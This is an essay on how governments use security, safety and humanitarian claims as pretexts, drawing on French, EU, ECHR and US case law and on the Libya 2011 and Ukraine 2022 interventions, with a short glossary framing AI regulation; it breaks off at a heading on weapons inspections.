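# Security, humanitarian and safety justifications as pretexts for state intervention, and safeguards against their abuse in AI

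## What a pretext is and how one is shown

A pretext is a stated reason for an action that hides the actor's real reason. Governments have many occasions to use one, because the law lets them do things in the name of security, safety or the protection of civilians that it otherwise forbids, such as invading a country, detaining a politician, switching off a network or blocking a sale. Lawyers and historians have long argued about such claims. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), since governments restrict the sale of AI chips on security grounds and some legislators want powers to halt AI development that they consider too dangerous. The danger may well be real, but a government that cites it may still have acted for another reason.

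In a French case from the 1870s, health rules were used as a pretext to save the state money. French rules put match factories in the first class of dangerous and unhealthy works, and prefects, the central government's officials in each department, had police powers over them. In August 1872 a new law gave the state a monopoly on matches and required it to expropriate the existing factories, which meant paying their owners. According to a treatise chapter by the jurist Édouard Laferrière, published online as the Revue générale du droit's *De l'incompétence* (2020), the finance minister tried to reduce the cost by telling prefects to expropriate only the factories with a valid licence and to shut the others under the health rules. The prefects were to mention neither the money nor the 1872 law, so that each order would look like purely a health measure. On 26 November 1875 the Conseil d'Etat,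 France's highest administrative court, annulled the closure of a factory at Saintines, north of Paris, because it found that the prefect had acted for the state's finances.

### Pretext and its near relatives

Critics of a government tend to call any bad intervention a pretext, which confuses pretexts with four other things. A government has mixed motives when its stated reason is sincere but it also has undeclared reasons. If the finance minister had truly feared fires at the unlicensed factories and also liked the saving, the health reason would have been incomplete but not a cover. Mandate drift is the use of a power granted for one purpose to pursue a wider or different one. It can begin with a completely honest purpose, as when officials discover years later that a fire inspectorate's files are useful for collecting taxes.

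An overbroad measure goes further than the threat requires, as when a prefect closes every workshop in a town because one burned down. An official makes an honest mistake when they act on a danger they wrongly believe is real.

The same facts can fit several of these descriptions. A sweeping order may come from panic or from an official who wanted one all along. The categories remain distinct because a claim's truth does not determine its sincerity. A minister can cite a real danger insincerely, as the French one did, or a non-existent danger in good faith. Proving whether a threat was real therefore does not by itself show whether it was used as a pretext.

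### Why security claims are hard to test

Security claims are hard to dispute because the government holds much of the evidence and keeps it secret. A factory owner can hire a chemist to dispute a health order, but someone restricted because of an intercepted phone call usually cannot hear the call. Urgency adds to the difficulty, because governments act before judges rule. The prefect issued his order against the Saintines factory in April 1874, and the court annulled it nineteen months later. A factory can reopen after that long, but a ruling that late can undo little of the effect of a war or an election-day network shutdown.

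A self-judging clause is a legal exception that lets the state invoking it decide whether the exception applies. Trade treaties contain wording of this kind, although trade panels have at least examined whether a state invoked it in good faith.

Even without such a clause, courts often practise deference, which means accepting the government's judgement on a matter such as security without deciding it afresh. This is defensible because judges have no intelligence service, and people may die if a judge wrongly blocks a justified measure. But deference can be broad, and it extends well beyond security. The European Court of Justice (2022), rejecting Poland's challenge to a regulation that ties European Union (EU) budget money to the rule of law, said that EU lawmakers have broad discretion when they make political, economic or social choices and complex assessments. That discretion covers,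 to some extent, even the finding of the basic facts. The court will strike down a measure chosen this way only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim.

### Misuse of power in French and EU law

French judges call the fault in the match case *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power. It arises when an order looks lawful because the right official signed it, in the right form, under a power that the statute really confers. The judge compares the purpose for which the statute conferred the power with the purpose for which the official used it, and annuls the order if they differ. The judge does not consider whether the order was wise. In Laferrière's account, a court may review whether a prefect was policing at all, but not how well.

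In the companion case, the Conseil d'Etat's *Laumonnier-Carriol*, the owner of a second match factory, at Angers, argued that the prefect had not even alleged a safety interest. The owner also argued that the closure defeated the 1872 law, which let the state close a factory only after expropriating it and paying for it. The court decided the case the same way as the Saintines case.

The challenger bears the burden of proof, and a French administrative judge of that period could not summon officials to explain their motives or open an inquiry into them. Proof had to come, as far as possible, from the administration's own papers: the reasons in the order, the letters around it, the instructions from above, and the minister's reply to the claim. Circumstances in the written file could also count if they pointed strongly and consistently to the same conclusion. The match manufacturers won because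 the finance minister had set out the scheme in a signed document, although closing unhealthy factories was the commerce minister's job. In 1878 the court annulled a ban on selling water from a private mineral spring, after the responsible minister's own statements showed that the ban was meant to protect a spring belonging to the state. The challenger lost where an order cited the upkeep of a public road and nothing in the file contradicted that reason. The test can expose a pretext when officials leave a record of it, but a finance minister who had given the same instruction orally might well have succeeded.

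EU law also sets a standard of proof for claims of pretext. In the Esedra case, which Lexnet's *Nordic Procurement Enforcement* reproduces, the EU judges required "objective, relevant and consistent evidence" that an authority acted for purposes other than the ones it stated. Few challengers have such evidence. Roman Abramovich, a businessman under EU sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine, told the EU's General Court that the Council, where the member states' governments sit, wanted to exploit his fame. The court rejected this on 9 September 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-358/25* (2026), the Council's general criteria explained the listing, because they cover leading businesspeople in sectors that bring the Russian government substantial revenue and Abramovich is the majority shareholder of the steel and mining company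 Evraz. A hidden motive is harder to show when the stated criteria already explain the decision. An authority could draft its criteria with a target in mind, but a challenger would then need evidence about the drafting.

Judges can also review a measure without considering its motive. EU law requires a measure to be appropriate to its aim and to go no further than necessary. The authority must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures, and the harm must not be out of proportion to the aim. The European Court of Justice applied this rule to the budget regulation, which Poland had portrayed as a way to evade the limits of the EU treaties. The court found that Poland had offered no evidence that lawmakers had overstepped their discretion. Abramovich likewise weakened his case by failing to propose a less restrictive alternative.

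A simpler check is whether the facts behind the stated reason exist. In 1914 the Conseil d'Etat annulled a prefect's refusal to let an owner build on the place Beauvau in Paris. The prefect had invoked a power to protect monumental views. The judges found that the square as a whole was not a monumental view, so nobody had to prove the prefect's real motive.

### The predominant purpose test

The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to restrict certain rights for listed purposes, and its Article 18 forbids them to use those restrictions for any other purpose. For a long time the article had little force because judges presumed good faith and, in some rulings, required "direct and incontrovertible proof" of the hidden purpose. In practice, according to Verfassungsblog (2017), an applicant needed something like a written agreement or oral evidence, which is exceptionally hard to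 obtain.

The European Court of Human Rights rewrote the test in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* on 28 November 2017. Vano Merabishvili, a former Georgian prime minister whose party had lost power the year before, went into pre-trial detention in May 2013. He claimed that the new government wanted a rival out of politics and, separately, that some months into his detention officials used it to extract information.

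The court first asks whether the restriction had a permitted purpose. The detention did, since there was a reasonable suspicion of a crime. The court then asks whether the authorities also pursued a purpose that the Convention does not permit and, if so, which of the two predominated. The judges look at all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose was. A government that truly wanted to investigate a crime and welcomed some side benefit had mixed motives and has not breached Article 18, but one that used the investigation mainly as a pretext has. If a restriction lasts for months, its main purpose must stay lawful throughout, so the test can also apply to mandate drift.

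The court dropped its requirement for direct evidence of an ulterior purpose. Neither side generally bears the burden of proof, because the judges examine all the material before them and can ask for more. If a government withholds what they ask for without a good explanation, they can draw inferences. The standard is still "beyond reasonable doubt", but strong, clear and concordant inferences can meet it. The court noted that inferences matter most when only the state holds the information, which is likely when an ulterior purpose is alleged.

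The court rejected Merabishvili's claim that his detention was politically motivated. Prosecutors had charged 35 former high officials of the old ruling party, which the court observed could equally reflect a purge or a wish to deal with wrongdoing that nobody could pursue while the party governed. The court gave heavy weight to the conduct of the Georgian judges. By September 2013, fourteen of the 35 were in detention and fourteen, including Merabishvili's co-accused, were free on bail. Hostile remarks by ministers could not prove a political motive for the detention without evidence that the judges who ordered it were following the government's wishes.

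The other claim succeeded, on circumstantial evidence. Merabishvili said officers had taken him from his cell on the night of 14 December 2013 to the chief prosecutor, who offered to release him in return for information about the death of a former prime minister and the bank accounts of the former president, Mikheil Saakashvili. The government denied the meeting and said the prison's cameras had erased their footage after 24 hours. A deputy minister who had overseen the camera system said it kept footage for a month, and road-traffic footage from that night still existed twenty days later. Investigators did not interview the prosecutor for almost three years. The court inferred that the meeting took place. Because the original grounds for detention had weakened by the time of the meeting, the court concluded that the main purpose of the detention had changed from investigating offences to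 obtaining information.

The judges found a breach by nine votes to eight. Three of the nine also rejected the predominance test. They thought it underrated the danger to democracy when a government prosecutes its opponents, and that authorities have intricate ways of making their aims look legitimate. The majority had reasoned that if any extra purpose were enough, the court would have to find a misuse of power each time a government pleaded two aims and the judges accepted only one. This reasoning works well where the hidden purpose is a side benefit, but less well where two purposes matter about equally, because the majority gave no method for comparing them.

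Claims still fail under the newer rules. In *Melia v. Georgia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that a detained opposition politician had not established an ulterior purpose for his detention. There was a reasonable suspicion against him, and the Georgian courts had cited the risks of flight, tampering with evidence and reoffending as reasons to detain him.

### The contrived reason

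The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the secretary of commerce, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and private organisations sued.

The court asked whether the law allowed such a question, whether the stated reason was sensible, and whether it was the actual reason. Ross won on the first two points. Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) summarises the ruling as finding the rationale reasonable and reasonably explained, but the decision unlawful because the rationale was contrived. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) quotes the court's finding that Ross's department had gone "to great lengths" to elicit a request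 for data from the Justice Department "or any other willing agency". According to The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies owe the public "genuine justifications", and that judicial review would otherwise be an "empty ritual".

The challengers had to show that the stated reason did not match the record, but they did not have to prove the real reason, and the court did not name one. Their task was therefore easier than an applicant's at the European Court of Human Rights. It was harder in other respects, because American judges normally consider only the file the agency compiled and look beyond it only after a strong showing of bad faith. According to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the dissenting justices feared that using this exception would create a new way to challenge official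 decisions solely as pretexts.

The majority kept this ground of challenge narrow. It accepted that an agency may typically have both stated and unstated reasons for a decision, and objected here because the *sole* stated reason seemed to be invented. An agency whose stated reason was partly genuine would probably survive, even if another motive mattered more. The ruling also left the government free to try again with a better explanation, as SCOTUSblog pointed out, but the government had told the justices that it had to finalise the form by the end of June. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the Justice Department announced on 2 July that the form would not include the question. The printing deadline was a large part of the reason, and with another year the government might have produced a more consistent record.

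### Five questions for an outside observer

Most wars, inspections and network shutdowns never come before a judge who can see the government's records of the decision. The legal tests still suggest five questions that anyone can investigate using the public record.

1. Did the government gather its evidence before it decided? In the census case the request for data came after the department had gone looking for one. Evidence that someone collects to support a settled decision tells us little about why they made it.
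2. Does the measure fit the stated threat? The finance minister sorted match factories by whether the state would owe their owners money, and a licence says little about whether a building will catch fire.
3. Was a milder measure available? If the government passed over one that would have worked as well, it needs an explanation. Critics have work to do here too: they should name the alternative and show that it would have met the threat.
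4. Did the government act as if it believed the threat? If the danger was to public health, one would expect the ministry responsible for unhealthy factories to take the lead. If the Georgian government had nothing to hide about the night in question, one would expect it to secure the prison footage.
5. Who gained? The French treasury stood to save the compensation. This is the weakest of the five questions taken alone, because governments also gain from measures that they adopt in good faith.

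An answer to one of these questions is evidence of pretext only to the extent that an honest government would have been unlikely to give the same answer. Officials who face a real attack may also act on weak evidence, choose too broad a measure and refuse to publish what they know. Conduct that makes no sense if the threat was real is stronger evidence of pretext, and a benefit that the government tried to hide is stronger evidence than one that everybody could see. Answering these questions requires records but not access to anyone's private thoughts, and a government that controls the records can make every question harder to answer.

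### The AI terms

Applying these questions to AI requires a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at the time it is made. Its developer produces it in a training run, a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well on the material it learns from. A large run can occupy thousands of AI chips, which are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Governments can forbid the sale of chips abroad, inspect a data centre, order a developer to stop a training run, or bar a finished model from certain uses. Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, has already gone to court over a Pentagon decision to label it a supply chain risk.

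## Humanitarian claims for war: Libya in 2011 and Ukraine in 2022

The United Nations (UN) Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, and the Security Council, a body of fifteen states whose five permanent members can each veto a decision, may authorise force. When a government invades another country to rescue that country's people without the Council's approval, lawyers call it a unilateral humanitarian intervention. Most states and international lawyers consider this illegal.

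The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, dealt with the risk of abuse in its first contested case. In October 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's wishes, saying it needed the mines as evidence. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible for the deaths but also found that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. It called Britain's claimed right of intervention a "manifestation of a policy of force". It said that such policies had led to serious abuses in the past and that the right would by its nature belong to the most powerful states. In 1986 the Court found that the United States' use of force was not an appropriate way to ensure respect for human rights in Nicaragua.

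Few governments have claimed a legal right to humanitarian intervention. Heller (2018), in *Symposium*, counts three that have (Britain, Denmark and Belgium, though Belgium did not want a general rule) and more than 130 that have condemned it. Even states whose invasions ended mass killing mostly gave other justifications. Tanzania, which overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979, and Vietnam, which drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia the same year, both claimed self-defence.

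### Rwanda and the responsibility to protect

The strongest reason to want an exception is the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* puts the dead at nearly one million in less than three months, while other estimates start at about half a million. The UN had some 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the killing began, and two weeks later the Security Council voted to cut them to about 270. Governments can also misdescribe a danger to stay out of a war, as American officials did when they avoided the word "genocide" for weeks, partly because they feared that it would oblige them to act.

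How many people an intervention could have saved is disputed. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist generally sceptical of such operations, calculated in 2001 that a large American force would have arrived too late for most of the victims but could still have saved about 125,000 people. Any safeguard against false humanitarian claims therefore has to be judged partly by whether it would have delayed such a force.

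However, the Security Council could legally have authorised a rescue on any day of the Rwandan genocide, but its members did not want to. Rwanda therefore strongly supports the case for intervention, but gives less support to letting states intervene without the Council's approval.

France eventually offered troops, and in June 1994 the Council authorised it to lead Opération Turquoise, a mission to protect civilians in south-west Rwanda. France had backed the Hutu government, and its troops arrived after the worst of the killing. Heller reports in *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention* that scholars generally agree France acted mainly to keep Rwanda out of the Anglo-American sphere of influence. French soldiers sheltered some surviving Tutsi, but many organisers of the genocide escaped through the French zone into Zaire. The Council limited the mandate to two months, and the French left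 on time.

In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed a doctrine called the responsibility to protect. It holds that a state has a duty to protect its people and that other states may have to step in when it fails. Military action would require a just cause, meaning large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, and would have to satisfy five further criteria:

- Right intention: the main purpose must be to stop or prevent the suffering. The commission said that overthrowing a government was not in itself a legitimate aim, although disabling its capacity to harm its people might be essential.
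- Last resort: the interveners must have tried the peaceful options, or have good reason to think that they would fail.
- Proportionate means: the force must be the minimum in scale, duration and intensity that will protect the people at risk.
- Reasonable prospects: the operation must be likely to succeed, and unlikely to cause more harm than inaction would.
- Proper authority: the states that want to act should go to the Security Council first.

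At a UN summit in 2005, all member states accepted a narrower version. They said they were ready to act collectively through the Security Council, case by case, to protect people from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, but they did not adopt the criteria. deGuzman, in *When Are International Crimes Just Cause for War?*, sees a critical flaw in this wording because it makes international crimes the threshold for intervention. The murder of a single prisoner can be a war crime, so a list of crimes is a poor guide to how much suffering would justify a war.

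Crooked Timber's *Alice in Rwandaland and through the looking glass* (2009) predicted that the responsibility to protect would become an "option to protect", which larger powers could use when they pleased, and that it would lead to more interventions like Operation Turquoise. In 2011, the UN Security Council applied the doctrine to Libya.

### Libya: what the Security Council authorised

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, their ruler since 1969. By mid-March government troops had retaken several towns and were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city. Gaddafi threatened to search it house by house and to show no mercy to those who kept fighting. On 17 March France's foreign minister, Alain Juppé, told the Security Council that it might have only hours left to act. The Council adopted Resolution 1973 that evening by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany,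 India and Russia abstaining.

The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011) includes the full text of the resolution. The Council demanded a ceasefire, banned flights over Libya and authorised states to take "all necessary measures", its usual phrase for military force, to protect civilians and the areas where they lived. It ruled out a foreign occupation force of any form in Libya. It also called for dialogue leading to political reforms, but did not authorise anyone to remove Gaddafi.

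The Council appointed a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions for an initial period of one year, but its authorisation of force had no sunset clause, a provision that ends a power on a set date unless it is renewed. The Council required only reports on the use of force. States had to inform the UN Secretary-General of their measures immediately, and the Secretary-General had to report to the Council within a week and then every month. The Council said it was ready to suspend or lift the measures, but that would have taken a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. These states were taking part in the bombing, and could therefore keep their mandate for as long as they wanted it. The Council ended it on 31 October, eleven days after rebels captured and killed Gaddafi.

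Several members foresaw the problem. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the resolution, how, or within what limits. India's representative pointed out that the UN's envoy had not yet reported. Brazil's ambassador, Maria Luiza Ribeiro Viotti, said that the text went beyond the Arab League's request, and feared that it might do more harm than good to the civilians it was supposed to protect.

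That evening, Germany's ambassador, who abstained, said that Gaddafi and his associates had to give up power immediately, and the British and Lebanese ambassadors said that the regime had lost its legitimacy. But the resolution's supporters presented its purpose as protecting civilians, and none of them told the Council that they would use it to bring down the government.

### From Benghazi to regime change

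French aircraft attacked on 19 March and stopped the advance on Benghazi. In *Oral evidence* (2016) to the British parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee, Lord Richards, who had led Britain's armed forces in 2011, described the plan for the campaign. Britain would evacuate its nationals, prevent the fall of Benghazi, and then pause so that politicians could try for a ceasefire and negotiate with Gaddafi. Britain's allies did not accept the pause, and Richards said that it won little support in London either, because events were moving so fast.

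By mid-April the American, French and British leaders had published a joint article saying that Gaddafi had to leave power. Richards told the committee that by then "we were all focused on regime change". NATO had taken command of the campaign and kept bombing for six more months. The rebels did most of the fighting, with help on the ground from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The committee reported in September 2016 that the government had overestimated the danger to civilians and overlooked a sizeable Islamist presence among the rebels. According to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*, the committee also found that once Benghazi was secure there were political options, including former prime minister Tony Blair's contacts with Gaddafi, which might have protected civilians and changed the regime at a lower cost. Nobody pursued these options. By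 the summer, in the committee's words, the limited intervention "had drifted into an opportunist policy of regime change".

The Foreign Affairs Committee based its view of the threat partly on the fact that Gaddafi's troops had retaken other towns, including Ajdabiya, without massacring the inhabitants. Gaddafi had also told rebels in Benghazi that they would be safe if they laid down their arms. This is decent evidence, but it was assembled afterwards. Alison Pargeter, a specialist on Libya, told the committee that it had been a very chaotic time and that it was difficult to establish what was happening on the ground. In March 2011 ministers faced a ruler making bloodthirsty threats and an army near a large city, and they had very little intelligence. They also remembered Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb troops murdered some 8,000 Muslim men and boys in 1995 after the UN had promised to protect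 them. The committee's chair, Crispin Blunt, told Euronews (2016) that this memory hung over the decision. Ministers may have believed in the threat even if they overstated it.

The case for a pretext is stronger for some of the allies than for others. Heller thinks there is considerable evidence that Britain, France and the United States acted mainly to remove Gaddafi, and points to their refusal to take up the Libyan government's almost immediate requests for a ceasefire. The committee's report also reproduced an email in which an adviser to Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, passed on an account of the French president's motives, which included a larger share of Libyan oil and a better standing at home. The account was second-hand, and it shows at most that France had mixed motives. The British military plan is evidence against a pretext, because it included a pause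 for talks with the regime, which a government that wanted regime change from the outset would hardly have allowed.

Libya therefore looks like a case of mandate drift. Many of those involved sincerely wanted to save Benghazi, but within a few weeks they were using the same mandate to win a civil war. Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention* reports that ministers disputed the committee's conclusions.

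Defenders of the campaign say the two aims could not be separated. Gaddafi's government announced a ceasefire on 18 March, but its troops were fighting in the outskirts of Benghazi the next morning, and it kept shelling the western city of Misrata for weeks. Richards said people came to see that protecting civilians "almost certainly" meant confronting the regime, which probably meant changing it. If NATO had stopped at Benghazi, it might have had to watch a massacre in Misrata or come back to fight again.

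This is a serious argument, and it may well be right for Misrata in April, but it fits almost any case. A government that has attacked its people can attack them again for as long as it exists, so on this reasoning every mandate to protect civilians is also a mandate to overthrow their government. If that was the intention, the Council should have voted on it, and Russia or China would probably have vetoed it. The argument would also be stronger if the allies had tried to get a ceasefire. In April Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, which the rebels rejected because it left him in power. Richards thought that Britain and its allies could have insisted on some kind of ceasefire, because the rebels depended on their support. Gaddafi might have broken that ceasefire too, but then the allies would have had evidence that only his removal would protect civilians.

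Rival militias and armed Islamist groups then took the place of a functioning state in Libya. The intervention may also have harmed people in Syria. Russia repeatedly vetoed Council action against the Syrian government during the civil war there, and Heller holds the United States and NATO at least partly responsible, because they had abused the authority that Russia let them have in Libya. Russia was also protecting a client in Syria and might have used its veto anyway, but NATO had given it a good reason to distrust the next humanitarian mandate.

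### Brazil's "responsibility while protecting"

Brazil had warned about the resolution in March, and in November 2011 it sent the UN a paper on how to control such mandates, an idea it called "responsibility while protecting". Brazil proposed that states exhaust peaceful means before they consider force. The Council, or in exceptional cases the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, would have to authorise any use of force. Each authorisation would have to be limited in its legal terms, operations and duration. The interveners would have to keep to the letter and spirit of the mandate and never cause more harm than they were sent to prevent. The Council would monitor how they interpreted its resolutions and hold them to account.

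In Libya, the ban on excessive harm would have been hard to enforce, because nobody could add up the harm until long after the war. The limit on duration would have been much more effective. If the authorisation had expired after ninety days, Britain, France and the United States would have needed nine Security Council votes and no veto to continue past the middle of June. They would have had to explain what they were doing, and Russia could have demanded a ceasefire in return for renewal. The drawback of such a sunset clause is that Russia could also have ended the operation while Misrata was still under fire. A short automatic extension while attacks on civilians continue would reduce this risk, but only if someone neutral decided whether the attacks were continuing.

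Western governments objected mainly to the demand that peaceful means come first in a strict sequence. In Rwanda the killers murdered most of their victims within weeks, and requiring rescuers to try every diplomatic step first would have led to more deaths. Brazil later softened this demand but then stopped promoting the proposal, and the Council never adopted the proposed monitoring procedure.

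### Russia's claim of genocide in Donbas

Russia had no mandate from the Council to use force in Ukraine. On 24 February 2022 President Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation" to protect people who, he said, had suffered eight years of genocide by the Ukrainian government. He meant the inhabitants of Donbas, the eastern region where Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed separatists since 2014. Putin also cited self-defence, on behalf of Russia and of two separatist republics in Donbas that Russia had recognised as states three days earlier.

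People had suffered on both sides of the front line in Donbas. The UN's human rights office counted more than 3,400 civilian deaths between 2014 and the end of 2021, including more than 2,000 in the first year and 25 in 2021. Genocide, in law, means acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Neither the UN office nor the international monitors in Donbas had reported any such acts.

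Russia's conduct did not fit the claim either. It sent columns towards Kyiv, hundreds of kilometres from the people it said it was rescuing. Putin said at the start that Russia did not plan to occupy Ukrainian territory, but seven months later he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, two of which, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, lie outside Donbas. Unlike the British in Benghazi, Russia had also had eight years to collect evidence. It could have taken Ukraine to the International Court of Justice at any time under the 1948 Genocide Convention, to which both countries belong, but it had not done so. On this record, the genocide claim was a pretext.

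The day after the invasion began, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against it. In March the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but the Assembly cannot order a state to withdraw.

### Why the Court could not rule on the invasion

The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if the states involved have consented, and Russia has never given the Court general consent to judge its wars. Ukraine therefore relied on the Genocide Convention, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's interpretation, application or fulfilment. On 26 February 2022 Ukraine made the unusual request that the Court declare Ukraine innocent of genocide. It also argued that Russia had broken the Convention by using force on the basis of a false accusation.

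Russia did not attend the first hearing but sent a letter saying that the legal basis of its operation was self-defence and that the Convention did not cover the use of force. Russia thus dropped Putin's public claim when a court was about to examine it.

On 16 March 2022 the judges ordered Russia, by thirteen votes to two, to suspend its military operations immediately. The order was provisional, meaning that it protected the parties' rights while the case went on, and Ukraine only had to show that the right it claimed was plausible. The judges said they had seen no evidence to substantiate Russia's allegation of genocide, and doubted that the Convention allowed a state to use force on another's territory to prevent or punish genocide. Provisional orders are binding, but the Court cannot enforce them, and Russia continued its military operations.

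The Court's judgment on jurisdiction, on 2 February 2024, went mostly against Ukraine, although 32 other states had intervened in the case. The judges now had to decide whether the acts that Ukraine complained of could breach the Convention, which requires states to prevent genocide and punish those who commit it. They reasoned that a state which makes a false accusation of genocide, even in bad faith, and then invades on that pretext has neither committed genocide nor failed to prevent or punish one. Such a state may well have broken the Charter's ban on force, but that ban is separate from the Convention, and Russia had not agreed to let the Court apply it. Ukraine relied on an earlier judgment in which the Court had said that states must stay within international law when they act to prevent genocide. The judges replied that this had not made the rules on force part of the Convention.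 By twelve votes to four, they found that they had no jurisdiction over the invasion or over Russia's recognition of the two republics.

Ukraine's remaining request is for a declaration that there is no credible evidence that it committed genocide in Donbas. Russia responded in late 2024 with counter-claims accusing Ukraine of genocide there, and in December 2025 the Court allowed them to go forward. The judges have not yet ruled on the merits. If they find for Ukraine, they will establish that the stated reason for the invasion was false, just as French judges once found that the place Beauvau was not a monumental view, but they will still be unable to declare the invasion illegal.

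### Would a legal right to intervene reduce pretexts?

Russia made its humanitarian claim even though almost every government rejects a right of humanitarian intervention. Many lawyers fear that recognising such a right would produce more such claims. The law professor Ryan Goodman argues in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006) that recognising the right would be at least as likely to reduce the number of wars with ulterior motives.

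Goodman begins by observing that governments nearly always justify wars on grounds the law accepts. If the law accepted humanitarian grounds, more leaders who wanted a war would cite them. His opponents must agree, because their fear of pretexts depends on it. Libya supports Goodman's observation, since Britain and France sought a Security Council resolution and built their public case around it. Russia fits only in part. Its legal argument was self-defence, but Putin's speech also alleged genocide as a moral justification, even though there was no legal right to go to war on humanitarian grounds.

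The next premise is that disputes over territory are more likely to become wars than disputes over the nature of a government. Goodman uses figures from the political scientists John Vasquez and Marie Henehan, who studied confrontations between 1816 and 1992 in which a state threatened or used force. When a major power confronted a minor one, the probability of war was 0.478 if the dispute was over territory and 0.122 if it was over government. Between two major powers, the probabilities were 0.42 and 0.056. A leader tempted into presenting a quarrel as humanitarian would then, on average, be less likely to end up at war.

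These numbers are the weakest part of the argument. The researchers had no category for humanitarian disputes, so Goodman uses disputes about regimes as the closest substitute, and he says his inferences are speculative. The main difficulty is that calling a dispute humanitarian may not change what is at stake. Territorial disputes may lead to war because people care intensely about land, in which case a government that wants a province will still want it whatever it tells the public. Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and wanted more land, so the conflict remained territorial even though Russia justified it with claims of genocide.

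Goodman argues that calling a war humanitarian can change the stakes over time, because leaders are held to what they say. Historians of empire use the term "blowback" for what happens when a government justifies a policy to the public with a story, and supporters who believe the story punish the government for departing from it. A leader who has promised to rescue people will find it hard to refuse a settlement that makes them safe, and even harder to demand territory. Goodman's example is Kosovo, where NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 to stop attacks on ethnic Albanians. NATO settled for less than it had demanded before the war, accepting UN control of Kosovo and no referendum on independence.

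In Libya, blowback seems to have both restrained and escalated the war. The humanitarian promise probably helped to keep Western armies out, and nobody annexed any territory. But it also expanded the war's aims. Once three leaders had told their voters that Gaddafi was a murderer of civilians, a ceasefire that left him in office would have looked like a betrayal. Many of the histories that Goodman draws on also describe governments whose rhetoric drew them deeper into a conflict.

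In Russia hardly anyone could hold the government to its stated reasons for war. Within ten days of the invasion, parliament had made "false information" about the army punishable by up to fifteen years in prison, and Russians could not safely point out that annexing Kherson had nothing to do with saving Donbas. Goodman expects this constraint to vary with the type of government. It looks weakest in autocracies, which critics of a legal right to intervene have good reason to worry about. Free debate does not guarantee the constraint either, as the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 showed.

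Finally, Goodman's argument holds only if a legal right would prevent more wars than it would encourage. A critic can object that a determined aggressor will attack under any label. Goodman replies that legalisation would then do no harm either, because such an aggressor does not need it. That is probably true of Russia in 2022, at least for the decision to invade.

It leaves out how other states respond. In March 2022 the governments that condemned the invasion did not first have to investigate whether there was a genocide in Donbas, because invading to stop one would have been illegal without the Security Council's approval even if the genocide had been real. If states had a legal right to intervene against genocide, governments friendly to Russia could have called for an inquiry and postponed their judgement until it reported. Jane Stromseth, another law professor whom Goodman cites, objects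 that a new legal basis for force, even one with criteria, would give states determined to fight another way to justify themselves. The Court's 2024 judgment also implies that there would often be no judge to apply the criteria, so the right would in practice be self-judging, with each state deciding whether its own war met them.

The critics also doubt that a ban leads to many deaths. Heller relies on a study by Andreas Krieg of nine interventions between 1991 and 2003, which found that only three were primarily humanitarian: northern Iraq, Somalia and East Timor. The Security Council had authorised the last two. By that count, the ban prohibited only one primarily humanitarian intervention in twelve years, in northern Iraq, and the United States, Britain and France carried it out anyway. Heller adds that interventions usually make things worse, and notes that Serb forces killed about five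 times as many civilians in Kosovo during NATO's bombing as before it. But that comparison cannot show what Serb forces would have done without the bombing. Counting past interventions also leaves out those that never took place, most notably in Rwanda.

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the American State Department, argues in *Humanitarian Intervention* that an absolute ban on the practice cannot survive if international law is meant to serve human purposes. He compares a rescuing state to an ambulance driver who runs a red light in an emergency, and wants the law to allow this. Just Security's *Humanitarian Intervention and Global Legal Norms* argues instead for making no legal exception and leaving it unclear whether a rescuing state will be punished, so that the state has to work harder to prove that the emergency is real. States treated northern Iraq in roughly this way in 1991.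 The Security Council had not authorised the safe havens for Kurdish refugees there, but none of the members that had voted for its resolution on the Kurds publicly challenged them.

The Libya and Ukraine cases both support this second view. Legalising humanitarian intervention would not have kept NATO within its mandate in Libya, and it would have given Russia an argument that it lacked in Ukraine. But the arrangement relies on other governments to forgive the right cases, and they forgive a powerful state or an ally more easily, so a small country that stopped a genocide next door could not count on being forgiven.

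## Weapons inspections in Iraq and Iran

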